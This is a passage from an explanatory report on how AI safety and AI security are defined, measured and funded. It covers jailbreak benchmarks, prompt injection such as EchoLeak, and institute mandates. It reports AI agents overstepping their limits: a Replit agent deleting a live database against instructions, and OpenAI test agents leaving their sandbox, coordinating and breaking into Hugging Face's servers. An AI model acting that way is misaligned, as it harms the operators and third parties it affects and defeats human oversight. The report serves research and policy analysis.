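*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), however, treats jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection. It follows a planned update to ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI vocabulary, which uses "jailbreaking" when the user supplies the instructions. The work's results page, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, describes its jailbreak score as a safety rating after a "prompt injection attack", although the attacks imitate users. NIST's broad definition of prompt injection also covers jailbreaking.

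Definitions differ on whether tricking a chatbot into revealing its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, counts as a jailbreak. It does under the planned ISO wording, because a user has made the system do something its developers did not intend. It probably doesn't under the definition used by Goel and colleagues, who reserve the word for attempts to get round safety constraints. Qi and colleagues class it as a breach of confidentiality. The developer may lose some intellectual property without anyone being endangered.

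### The same requests with and without an attacker

MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks for the AI industry, has measured how much safety training loses under attack. It started with a safety benchmark from *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025), which covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, hate, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. The benchmark has more than 24,000 test prompts in each supported language, some public and some secret, written to imitate both naive and knowledgeable users. Other AI models apply a written standard to judge only whether each answer is hazardous, regardless of the user's intentions.

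Goel and colleagues then added an attacker. They sent 1,200 of the public prompts to 39 text models, transformed the same prompts with publicly known attacks, and sent them again. Because the hazards and the judge stayed the same, they could attribute the change in the results to the attacks. They call this change the resilience gap:

$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe answers to plain requests (\%)} - \text{safe answers under attack (\%)}$$

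A year later, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, with fewer models and a stricter procedure. All models in both releases were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters.

| Release | Models | Original prompts | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, text | 39 | 1,200 | 20.1% | 39.9% | 19.8 |
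| October 2025, text with images | 5 | 400 | 16.8% | 42.0% | 25.3 |
| October 2026, text | 8 | 264 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 7.6 |

All 39 text models in the first release did worse under attack, and 35 dropped at least one grade on a five-grade scale. The gap between scores with and without attacks was smaller in 2026, but this is not good evidence of progress because the models, prompts, attacks and judge had all changed. Among the three smallest models in the 2026 test, the average gap was about 21 points, about the same as before.

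Maple and colleagues selected the prompts by testing them on 12 systems, so the figure of 11.1% also does not estimate how often ordinary users receive unsafe answers. They kept the prompts that at least two systems answered unsafely, and from these favoured the ones that most systems handled safely, so that the attacks would have some safe behaviour to undermine.

Attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers most for the hazards that the models had handled best. The rate rose from 1.6% to 16.7% for violent crime and from 3.7% to 17.9% for indiscriminate weapons. For sexual content, where models often gave unsafe answers to plain requests, it fell slightly, from 20.3% to 17.7%. The ratio between the unsafe rates of the worst and best categories fell from 13 with plain requests to about 1.5 under attack. A company that picked a model for its excellent record on plain questions about weapons would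 have learned little about how it would respond to an attacker.

The 2026 release leaves out one of the 12 hazards, specialised advice on subjects such as medicine and law. Under the safety standard, a model may answer such questions fully if it adds that it is not a professional and may make mistakes. Anyone who jailbreaks a model is already ignoring such warnings, so Maple and colleagues saw little use in testing whether an attacker could remove them. The disclaimer is a reasonable safety measure but has no security value. Qi and colleagues make a similar point about watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated text. Watermarks help readers when nobody is trying to remove them, but in theory there is an unmarked version of any watermarked document with the same meaning.

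### Averaging over attacks

The jailbreak benchmark includes an attacker, but its main score is still an average. Let u equal 1 if attack k on request i produces an unsafe answer, and 0 if it does not. For N requests and K attacks, the benchmark's unsafe rate and the rate for an attacker who can try every attack are

$$U_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u_{ik}, \qquad U_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{k}\, u_{ik}$$

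The October 2026 results cover 11 attacks. Suppose one attack always works on a model and the other ten never do. The model's average unsafe rate under attack is 1/11, or about 9%, but an attacker who tries all 11 will always succeed. If the model also gives unsafe answers to 11% of plain requests, its resilience gap is minus two points, and it appears safer under attack.

The actual differences between attacks were smaller, but still large. The most effective category produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while several others stayed between 12% and 15%. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that weak attacks dilute the score, and that because an attacker needs only one success, any rate of unsafe answers above zero might represent nearly the same risk. They offer the benchmark as a way to compare systems and encourage improvement, not as an assessment of risk.

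Three of the large models tested in 2026 had negative gaps. Maple and colleagues could not determine why. The models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the altered requests, and the judge may have failed to understand some of the answers. A model would also score well on safety if it refused anything resembling an attack, including harmless requests. A buyer should therefore look at what a model can do as well as at its safety scores.

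Even the worst result across these 11 attacks would be only a lower limit on what an attacker could do, since the testers sent each prompt once and never adapted it after a refusal.

### Does a useless answer count as a failure?

Qi and colleagues count any broken safeguard as a security failure, even if the model's answer is useless, such as a crude bomb recipe. Critics of jailbreak research dismiss such cases. Security researchers normally judge a safeguard separately from the consequences of its failure. For example, a locksmith who opens a bank's new vault has found a serious fault even if the vault is still empty.

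The 2026 benchmark's scoring system separates the two sides of this argument. Maple and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 2 on "enablement", which is whether it gives information that materially helps someone do harm, and from 0 to 2 on "legitimization", which is whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable. For nine of the 11 hazards, a score of 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation. A model that supplies a useless bomb recipe as though this were a routine task therefore fails on legitimization alone. A critic who cares only about practical danger would count only the enablement score, as the benchmark does for the other two hazards, privacy and sexual content.

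This rule favours the security side of the argument, but not completely. A model that drops its refusal and gives a neutral description of common knowledge scores 1 on both scales and passes, although its safeguard may have failed. The published results combine the two scales, so readers cannot tell how many of the unsafe answers under attack would have helped a criminal.

Even experts find usefulness hard to judge. Before the main annotation began, nine reviewers independently assessed 40 answers, and they agreed more on whether an answer was unsafe than on what was wrong with it. Reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict of safe or unsafe, 0.63 for enablement and 0.54 for legitimization. An earlier benchmark, StrongREJECT, took the critics' concern further by scoring how specific and convincing an answer was. Its designers argued that simply counting successes can exaggerate an attack's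 effectiveness when the model stops refusing but offers little useful help.

More recent tests focus on requests whose answers could help someone cause serious harm. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold. For two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) below an estimated cost of $14,000.

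*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported similar differences in how long it took the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to defeat safeguards. The institute succeeded against every leading system it tested, but it needed about five hours to obtain help with biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Davies attributed the gains to engineering effort and found that more capable models were hardly more resistant.

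By a strict worst-case standard, all of these models failed. Yet a safeguard that takes seven hours to defeat will stop many people who would have spent only ten minutes trying. Attackers also need to expect a result worth their time or money, so the critics' question about usefulness remains relevant to security. The longer times for biological misuse suggest that developers make some safeguards stronger than others because of the harm that would follow if they failed, and so use a judgement about safety to decide how much to spend on security.

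### Why pictures were easier

Researchers spent a decade trying to make models robust to small adversarial changes to images, without fully solving the problem. Rando and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that work on language models is in a worse state, because the problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate.

The formula for worst-case loss is hard to apply to language models because both the permitted attacks and the loss are hard to define. For a picture, researchers can define the set of permitted attacks A as every change smaller than some limit. The loss is easy to state, since a picture of a stop sign should still get the label "stop sign" after a faint change. A language model has no single task, so there is no short list of correct answers to a request, and an attacker can write any text. Gilmer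 and colleagues criticised the limit on changes to pictures as unrealistic, but it let researchers check whether a defence met its stated goal.

Maple and colleagues also could not always reproduce the success rates that earlier papers had claimed for attacks. One reason was that researchers had defined success differently. Some counted any response that was not a refusal, others required a serious attempt at an answer, and others required an answer that achieved the harmful aim. The models had also changed, and an attack designed for one model may work poorly on another.

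Even with an agreed definition, someone has to judge thousands of answers. In a check against human verdicts on 859 answers, the 2026 benchmark's automatic judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If p is the true share of unsafe answers and these error rates held throughout the benchmark, the measured share would be

$$0.836\,p + 0.379\,(1-p) = 0.379 + 0.457\,p$$

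This is at least 37.9% even if every answer is safe. But the measured share under attack was 18.7%, so the judge must have raised fewer false alarms in the benchmark than in the check. Perhaps the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. Readers therefore cannot use the published error rates to correct the main result. This problem does not arise when testing a classifier on stop signs. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise, and consider the judge stable enough only for comparing systems.

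### Making a behaviour rare does not remove it

Safety training lowers the probability of harmful answers but usually does not reduce it to zero. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within its mathematical framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will trigger it, and that longer prompts can make the behaviour more likely.

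A simplified version of the argument treats the model as a mixture of two writers. The well-behaved writer produces nearly all the text, and the badly behaved one has a tiny weight α. Suppose an attacker can write sentences that are each r times as likely to come from the bad writer as from the good one. By the ordinary rule for updating probabilities, the odds that the bad writer will continue the text after n such sentences are

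$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\; r^{\,n}$$

If α is one in a million and r is 2, the odds reach about even after 20 sentences, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. If better training makes the bad writer a thousand times rarer, ordinary users will see a thousandth as many bad answers, but the attacker will need only ten more sentences. Ford and colleagues' formula for image classifiers similarly implies that a vast reduction in random errors makes an attack only slightly harder.

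A real developer has more options than this theoretical model allows. The proof concerns which prompts exist, but an attacker still has to find one. Training might also reduce r by making the language model less likely to continue in the style of a suspicious prompt. The developer could also limit the length of prompts or use a separate filter to block answers after the model writes them. The theorem is a good argument against relying on safety training alone, but it doesn't establish how long an attack would take. The planned ISO text similarly states that developers cannot prevent jailbreaks entirely but can make them less frequent and less damaging.

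### Agents that can do damage themselves

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as email, databases or a computer's command line, to carry out a task in several steps. In a chat, a successful attack produces bad text that somebody still has to act on, whereas an agent may act on it at once. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. A specially written email could cause the assistant to expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. (Jinhu Qi, who led the survey, is not the Xiangyu Qi who led the 2024 framework.)

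Qi, Li and colleagues group safety with robustness, and privacy with system security. This puts robustness on the safety side, as CSET did for image classifiers. EchoLeak doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the assistant's failure to cope with an unusual input was a lack of robustness, and the result was a breach of privacy. The survey also divides an agent's work into five stages: perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning. This division may be more useful to an engineer because it shows where to put a check. For example, the assistant could examine the email on arrival and ask for permission before it sends any data.

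Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their categories from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. They measure consistency (whether an agent behaves the same way each time), robustness, predictability (whether it knows when it is likely to fail) and safety. By safety they mean only that failures have limited consequences:

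$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}\left[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}\right]$$

They tested 15 models under natural variation and accidental faults, and deliberately left out attacks. But their research agenda notes that prompt injection affects all four categories: an agent under attack behaves inconsistently, is sensitive to malicious input, fails to recognise that something is wrong, and may do unlimited harm.

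An agent that commits a violation of the maximum severity, 1, in 1% of tasks scores 0.99 on this formula, but it scores 0 on tasks where an attacker can trigger the violation at will. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score because, even without attackers, good results elsewhere could hide rare but catastrophic actions in an average.

The robustness results also bear on attacks. Most agents coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding, but many did worse with harmless changes of wording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Nobody designed these variations to cause failures, but a jailbreaker also changes the wording while keeping the aim, and might exploit a related weakness. However, the tests measured success at ordinary tasks, not refusals.

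It is hard to keep attackers out of such a test. One of the two sets of tasks simulates customers who contact an airline, and the agent's rules include checking identities and resisting attempts to get round company policy. A customer who keeps pressing for a refund he is not owed is trying to make a safeguard fail, even though he is not hacking anything.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a small model that reviews an agent's actions. The paper puts both attacks and the agent's own errors under "safety", rather than dividing them between safety and security. Each unsafe record gets three labels: where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm followed. The labels might look like this for EchoLeak and for a well-known accident in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database against explicit instructions.

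| | EchoLeak | Replit's database |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | Malicious text in an email | The agent's own reasoning |
| How the agent failed | Trusted outside information without checking it | Ran a destructive command |
| Harm | Exposure of private data | Loss of data |

Only the first label depends on whether there was an attacker. If a hidden instruction had caused the deletion at Replit, the other two labels could have stayed the same. Requiring a person's approval before an agent deletes a live database could also have remained one of the remedies.

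## Funding programmes and public institutes: which problems come first

A funding agency has to tell applicants what it won't pay for, so it has less freedom than a company to avoid classifying work as safety or security. A company can require a person's approval before an agent deletes a database and never decide whether that rule is for safety or security. Two American agencies published lists of what they wouldn't fund, and each excluded much of what the other wanted to fund.

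### Two calls for proposals

In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at American universities, asked for proposals on "learning-enabled" systems, meaning those with machine learning components. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years, in partnership with the philanthropic organisations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF wanted systems that stay safe in unfamiliar conditions and during rare, extreme events ("tail risks"). It argued that a fixed set of test examples gives only limited assurance about new conditions. Applicants had to define safety precisely for their system and state which assumptions about its surroundings that safety depended on.

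The managers refused to fund research on securing systems against adversaries. They also refused proposals that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks.

Four years earlier, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA had made nearly the opposite choice. *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) asked for defences against attackers who make a system misbehave by manipulating its inputs, in use or during training. It excluded "general noise robustness", on the grounds that an attacker can reliably produce inputs that random noise would almost never produce. It also excluded data theft, privacy and conventional cybersecurity. Of the three properties of information security, GARD therefore dealt mainly with integrity.

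Going by the wording of the two calls, the agencies would probably have treated proposals about a self-driving car like this:

| Proposal | NSF, 2023 | DARPA, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Read stop signs correctly in snow | Fund | Reject |
| Resist stickers designed to fool the classifier | Reject | Fund |
| Search simulations for realistic scenes that make the car crash | Fund | Reject |
| Stop a rival from copying the classifier by querying it | Reject | Reject |
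| Read ordinary signs a little more accurately | Reject | Reject |

No researcher could choose between the two programmes, because DARPA stopped accepting GARD proposals in April 2019. But the table shows that work spanning both topics would have been an awkward fit for either programme. One example is Hendrycks and Dietterich's finding that a broken defence against attacks still made a classifier more stable under tilting and blur.

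The terms the agencies used did not reliably show which problems they funded. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which announced GARD, used an altered stop sign as its example and called the problem an "acute safety challenge". The agencies also asked for "robustness" in both calls, and applicants had to read the exclusions to find out which kind was meant.

There was a reasonable case for NSF's exclusion. Hendrycks and colleagues had rated adversarial robustness as hardly neglected in 2021, and a popular topic can easily use up a small budget. The exclusion was also easier to defend because others were funding the excluded work.

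### Adversaries without attackers

NSF spent $10.9 million on its first 11 projects. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison proposed methods for detecting data unlike anything a system normally receives. A team from Virginia Tech and Berkeley worked on distribution shift in power systems, including stress tests for rare events.

The University of Virginia's CRASH project ("Challenging Reinforcement-learning based Adversarial scenarios for Safety Hardening") looks for rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails, then improves the software so that the failure does not recur. Another grantee team, at the University of Pennsylvania and Berkeley, considered adversarial training. In an interview published by Penn's GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory, a researcher described this as taking the worst case one expects to see and making the system robust to it.

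NSF thus excluded research on attackers but allowed the mathematics used to defend against them. A grantee could train a self-driving car for the worst weather in a specified set of conditions, using the same min-max optimisation as a defence against stickers meant to fool the car. The research was eligible if the conditions arose naturally, but not if an attacker had planned them. This seems a sensible limit for a programme on accidents, since worst-case search is useful even when no one wants the car to crash.

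DARPA's scoring system had a blind spot on the other side. Let N be a model's accuracy when nobody attacks it, P its accuracy under attack with no defence, B its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and M its accuracy under attack with the new one. DARPA set targets for two ratios:

$$\text{figure of merit} = \frac{M-P}{N-P}, \qquad \text{improvement over baseline} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

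The first is the share of lost accuracy that the new defence recovers. If an attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 10% and the new defence restores it to 70%, the figure of merit is 60/80, or 0.75. If an older defence restored it only to 40%, the improvement is 60/30, or 2. Both results would have met DARPA's targets for images in the programme's middle phase, which were 0.7 and 2.

For the last phase, DARPA wanted a figure of merit above 0.95. It also wanted an improvement, meaning the new defence's figure of merit divided by the old one's, above 3 for images and above 100 for sound and video. A perfect defence has a figure of merit of 1, so the sound and video target could be met only if the old defence recovered less than 1% of the lost accuracy.

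Neither ratio reflects how well the defended model performs in fog, or even on clean pictures. DARPA planned to consider other measures, such as computing cost and mistakes in detecting attacks, and said it wanted systems that could handle the disturbances of real-world operation. But it set numerical targets only for recovery from attacks. A team could have met both targets with a defence that made a classifier harder to fool but worse in fog, as adversarial training did for Ford and colleagues.

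### From two programmes to one

GARD ended more or less on schedule. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA passed some of the programme's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing in fiscal 2025. DARPA's *GARD* page lists the tools the researchers made public, including Armory, a platform for testing defences, and APRICOT, a set of pictures for studying printed patches that fool object detectors.

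A DARPA official described the resulting defences as state of the art, though they could still be weak. DARPA then took up the more basic question of whether the known attacks work in the field. Its *SABER* programme aims to build a team that attacks military AI systems in realistic conditions, because nobody had practically demonstrated those attacks in operational settings. The agency says the security risks on a battlefield "remain largely unknown". Gilmer and colleagues had raised much the same doubt about attacks on stop signs in 2018, a year before GARD began.

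The NSF programme had two application deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, and NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page now lists it as archived.

On 1 June 2026 the two agencies announced a joint programme, AI Forge, with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 research challenges in three areas: interpretability (making a model's behaviour understandable to people), control (making systems reliably do what people intend) and adversarial robustness. The programme overlaps with both agencies' earlier programmes, though neither agency presents it as a successor to its own. Attacks come mainly under adversarial robustness, and accidents mainly under control, which includes learned skills that fail in new situations and estimating rare but catastrophic failures.

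One challenge requires expertise in both AI safety and AI security. When a system keeps learning from new data, researchers need ways to tell harmless distribution shift from data that an attacker has planted. NIST had described the same difficulty with attack detectors in industrial plants.

However, the application rules could bring back the old division. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a university may submit only one short proposal in each cycle, addressing one challenge in one area. Projects last 12 months, and the first cycle capped each project's budget at $1.5 million. In August 2026 the site listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects, so it is too early to know which challenges will receive funding.

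The purpose has also narrowed. NSF's 2023 call named healthcare, criminal justice and finance among the settings where safety mattered, whereas NSF describes AI Forge as a national security programme. A team adapting a tumour detector to a new scanner could still use similar methods, but it would have to explain why soldiers or intelligence officers need them.

### The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

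Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, would become the AI Security Institute. The government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as the use of AI to help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

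Classified by the direction of harm, those examples are safety problems, because the victims are outside the AI system. None of them is an attack on an AI system. In the institute's new name, "security" mainly means the security of the country and its citizens.

The institute had previously used "security" differently. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that its definitions of AI safety and AI security were compatible with their own, in which security means protecting the system from outsiders. They also worried that academics might ask for "AI safety" rules with attacks in mind, and that policymakers used to a narrower meaning would leave attacks out. The renaming creates the opposite risk, that a government signing an agreement on "AI security" may think it has covered weapons and crime while its engineers think they have promised to protect models from theft.

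Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said it had focused on security from the start.

The claim is easier to defend for the institute's daily work than for its mandate. The government's 2023 plan, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, listed societal impacts, such as biased outputs and discrimination, among the subjects the institute would evaluate. Removing bias from those subjects changed the mandate. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that his department was dealing with bias through other work, including a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. This moved responsibility for bias away from the body best placed to test unreleased models.

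Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the scope of its AI institute, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He told LBC it was unclear whether there was still any plan for the harms the government had promised to tackle through the institute. The AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, saw a turn towards using advanced AI in defence. It objected that such models have cyber vulnerabilities of their own and could therefore threaten national security. This objection concerns AI security in the other sense, protecting the model itself.

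Fortune (2025) asked Hogarth why the institute no longer focused on societal risks or on AI getting out of human control. The fear that it had dropped work on loss of control turned out to be mostly wrong. Kyle's letter had already cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. The fund had grown to about £27 million by February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft joined.

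Alignment research studies problems that can arise without an attacker, a criminal or a foreign power. A model that pursues the wrong goal because of a flaw in its training is a safety problem by either of the usual rules. The institute also continues to test safeguards against jailbreaks, which is AI security in the engineers' sense, and provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, which still has "safety" in its title. Its technical work remains broader than its new name suggests. Its work on bias did change, but someone who judged the institute only by its research on dangerous capabilities could easily miss that.

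In June 2025 the United States renamed the AI Safety Institute at NIST the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has neither "safety" nor "security" in its name. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he still gave the center extensive security work. It would test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and look for backdoors and other vulnerabilities in foreign AI systems.

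The American mandate includes searching for backdoors, which makes it closer than Kyle's list to what engineers mean by security. CAISI also helped to shape AI Forge, which calls for research on systems whose goals differ from their operators' goals. In both countries, research on misaligned models continued after "safety" was removed from an institute's name.

### What safety researchers publish

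A research community may still work on subjects that governments drop. In July 2025 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,780 papers on AI safety and 1,775 on AI ethics. They compared safety with ethics rather than security, but their counts show where safety researchers place robustness.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that terms for out-of-distribution errors and backdoor attacks appeared only in the safety papers. Research on adversarial attacks was also characteristic of the safety papers, while bias, injustice and the lack of any way to appeal against an automated decision were characteristic of the ethics papers. This suggests that safety researchers mostly follow the broad definition, which includes attacks, and that bias, the subject the British institute dropped, belongs mainly to AI ethics.

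Safety and ethics researchers both study distribution shift, but they look for different harms. When a hospital changes its scanner, a safety researcher might measure how much accuracy a tumour detector loses, while an ethics researcher might ask whether the loss falls mainly on one group of patients. Average accuracy could stay the same while the detector got better for men and worse for women, and only the ethics researcher's measurement would reveal it. Ethics papers have also begun to cover jailbreaks and poisoned data.

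Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify papers from the two fields and checked 272 of the results by hand. They found that more than 95% of the papers stayed within their own field or mentioned the other only superficially. About a fifth of these papers dealt with robustness and resistance to attacks. None of the 91 papers that engaged most closely with the other field, whether to work with it or to reject it, dealt with either topic. Those 91 were much more likely to discuss which values AI systems should serve.

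These figures depend on how one selects safety papers. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended an existing collection with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They found these through earlier surveys, including "Concrete Problems". A paper on adversarial examples from one of those laboratories could enter the collection, while a similar paper by a security group elsewhere might not. The study is good evidence about people already known for safety research, but it can't show how the whole literature on attacks divides between safety and security.

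### What companies fear and what attackers do

Companies have been less interested in adversarial examples than researchers have. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed machine learning developers and people responsible for security at 28 organisations. Twenty-five said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine learning systems. The organisations most often named poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most, well ahead of adversarial examples. They remembered Tay as an example of how such an attack could damage a company's reputation.

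Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. When asked about attacks, the practitioners worried about leaks of business information, unreliable decisions and someone introducing bias into a model. The last two would look like safety or ethics problems if they happened by accident. People who run these systems apparently think first about the damage and care less about which field studies the cause.

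A later survey by Grosse and colleagues, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2024), asked 271 practitioners how they used AI and compared the answers with the six most studied kinds of attack. All six could apply in practice, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information about the model or its data that real attackers rarely have. A carmaker that copied its threat model from a research paper might spend heavily on protection from someone with a complete copy of its classifier, when an attacker is more likely to put a printed image in front of the car's camera.

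Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) made the same complaint in the title of *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Most academic attacks on image classifiers use gradients to find the small change to an input that will most increase the model's error. The 100 phishing pages that NIST cites, with their cropped and blurred logos, come from this paper.

Apruzzese and colleagues also described how a large company such as Facebook detects abuse. It combines several models with fixed rules and other checks, so an attacker who fools one classifier may still get caught. Because the attacker has to get past the whole system, a clever attack is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success enough to justify the extra effort. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want researchers to state costs in their threat models. They don't conclude that research on attacks is useless, and they call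 for more cooperation between universities and companies.

This evidence suggests shifting funding from faint pixel patterns to tests of complete systems, roughly as DARPA did with SABER. It also weakens the practical difference between attacks and accidents. An accident programme and a security programme might both have reason to fund a detector that can read blurred logos.

But evidence about what attackers do now is a weak basis for a research programme that takes years. Criminals use crude methods partly because those methods work, and they may switch to others if companies fix the weaknesses or if software makes sophisticated attacks easy. The surveys are also limited, because companies can't report attacks on their models that they have no means of detecting.

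### Should safety money go where capability does not help?

NSF's other exclusion, of safety gained mainly through better standard performance, is unrelated to attackers. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to make models more capable. If a more capable model also reads snowy signs better, a safety budget might do more good elsewhere.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test in *Safetywashing*. Their title refers to presenting progress in general capability as progress in safety. They gave dozens of models a set of general benchmarks and combined the results into one capability score, using the weighted sum that accounts for as much as possible of the variation among the models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark followed that score, by comparing the order in which the two ranked the models. If n models have no ties and d is the difference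 between a model's two ranks, this correlation is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose that five classifiers have these ranks, with 1 the best:

| Classifier | General capability | Signs in snow | Signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The squared differences add up to 2 for snow, which gives a correlation of 0.9, and to 26 for stickers, which gives −0.3. On these invented figures, Ren and colleagues would regard the snow test as largely another measure of capability and would prefer safety researchers to work on stickers.

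Ren and colleagues found that scores on many well-known safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' general capabilities. Among robustness tests, older ones that try to mislead language models with tricky wording largely tracked capability, but resistance to jailbreaks and image classifiers' resistance to gradient-based attacks did not. They concluded that safety research should concentrate on goals that can be empirically separated from general capability progress.

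Applied to robustness, this principle favours work on attacks over much of the work on distribution shift. Taori and colleagues had found that accuracy on new photographs mostly follows accuracy on old ones, and their "effective robustness" measure similarly removes the effect of ordinary accuracy. NSF's two exclusions therefore conflicted, because one steered applicants away from problems that better models would solve anyway, while the other excluded attacks, which were among the clearest examples of problems that better models had not solved.

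The principle has some weaknesses as a funding rule. Even when the correlation is high, the best model may not be good enough, because the correlation only measures how the models rank. Classifier A could lead on both tests and still misread a fifth of snowy signs. A hazard that future models will reduce can also injure people exposed to today's models. And a correlation doesn't establish its cause. The most capable models tend to come from companies that can also afford the most safety training, so benchmark scores might rise with capability because of that training.

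Later results on jailbreaks are mixed. Davies found that more capable models were hardly more resistant, which supports Ren and colleagues. In the 2026 MLCommons benchmark, however, the three smallest models lost far more under attack than the others on average. If larger models are now more resistant, jailbreak test results may be starting to correlate with capability too, but eight models are too few to establish that.

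In 2026, Rabanser and colleagues tested agents for accidental failures, without attackers, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. By the test of Ren and colleagues, that would make work on failures caused by harmless changes of wording a better use of safety money than older robustness results suggested.

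## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: an AI system as the intruder

NSF and DARPA could fund work on accidents separately from work on attacks partly because they assumed an attacker would be a person. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human attacker directed them, and OpenAI had not intended them to leave the test. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, called the event an "accidental cyberattack", which is close to a contradiction under most of the classifications discussed so far.

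### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. The agent proves its success by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off some of the safeguards in its products and relied on keeping the agents off the internet.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 of the company's dataset-processing workers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and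 disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July.

The best account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

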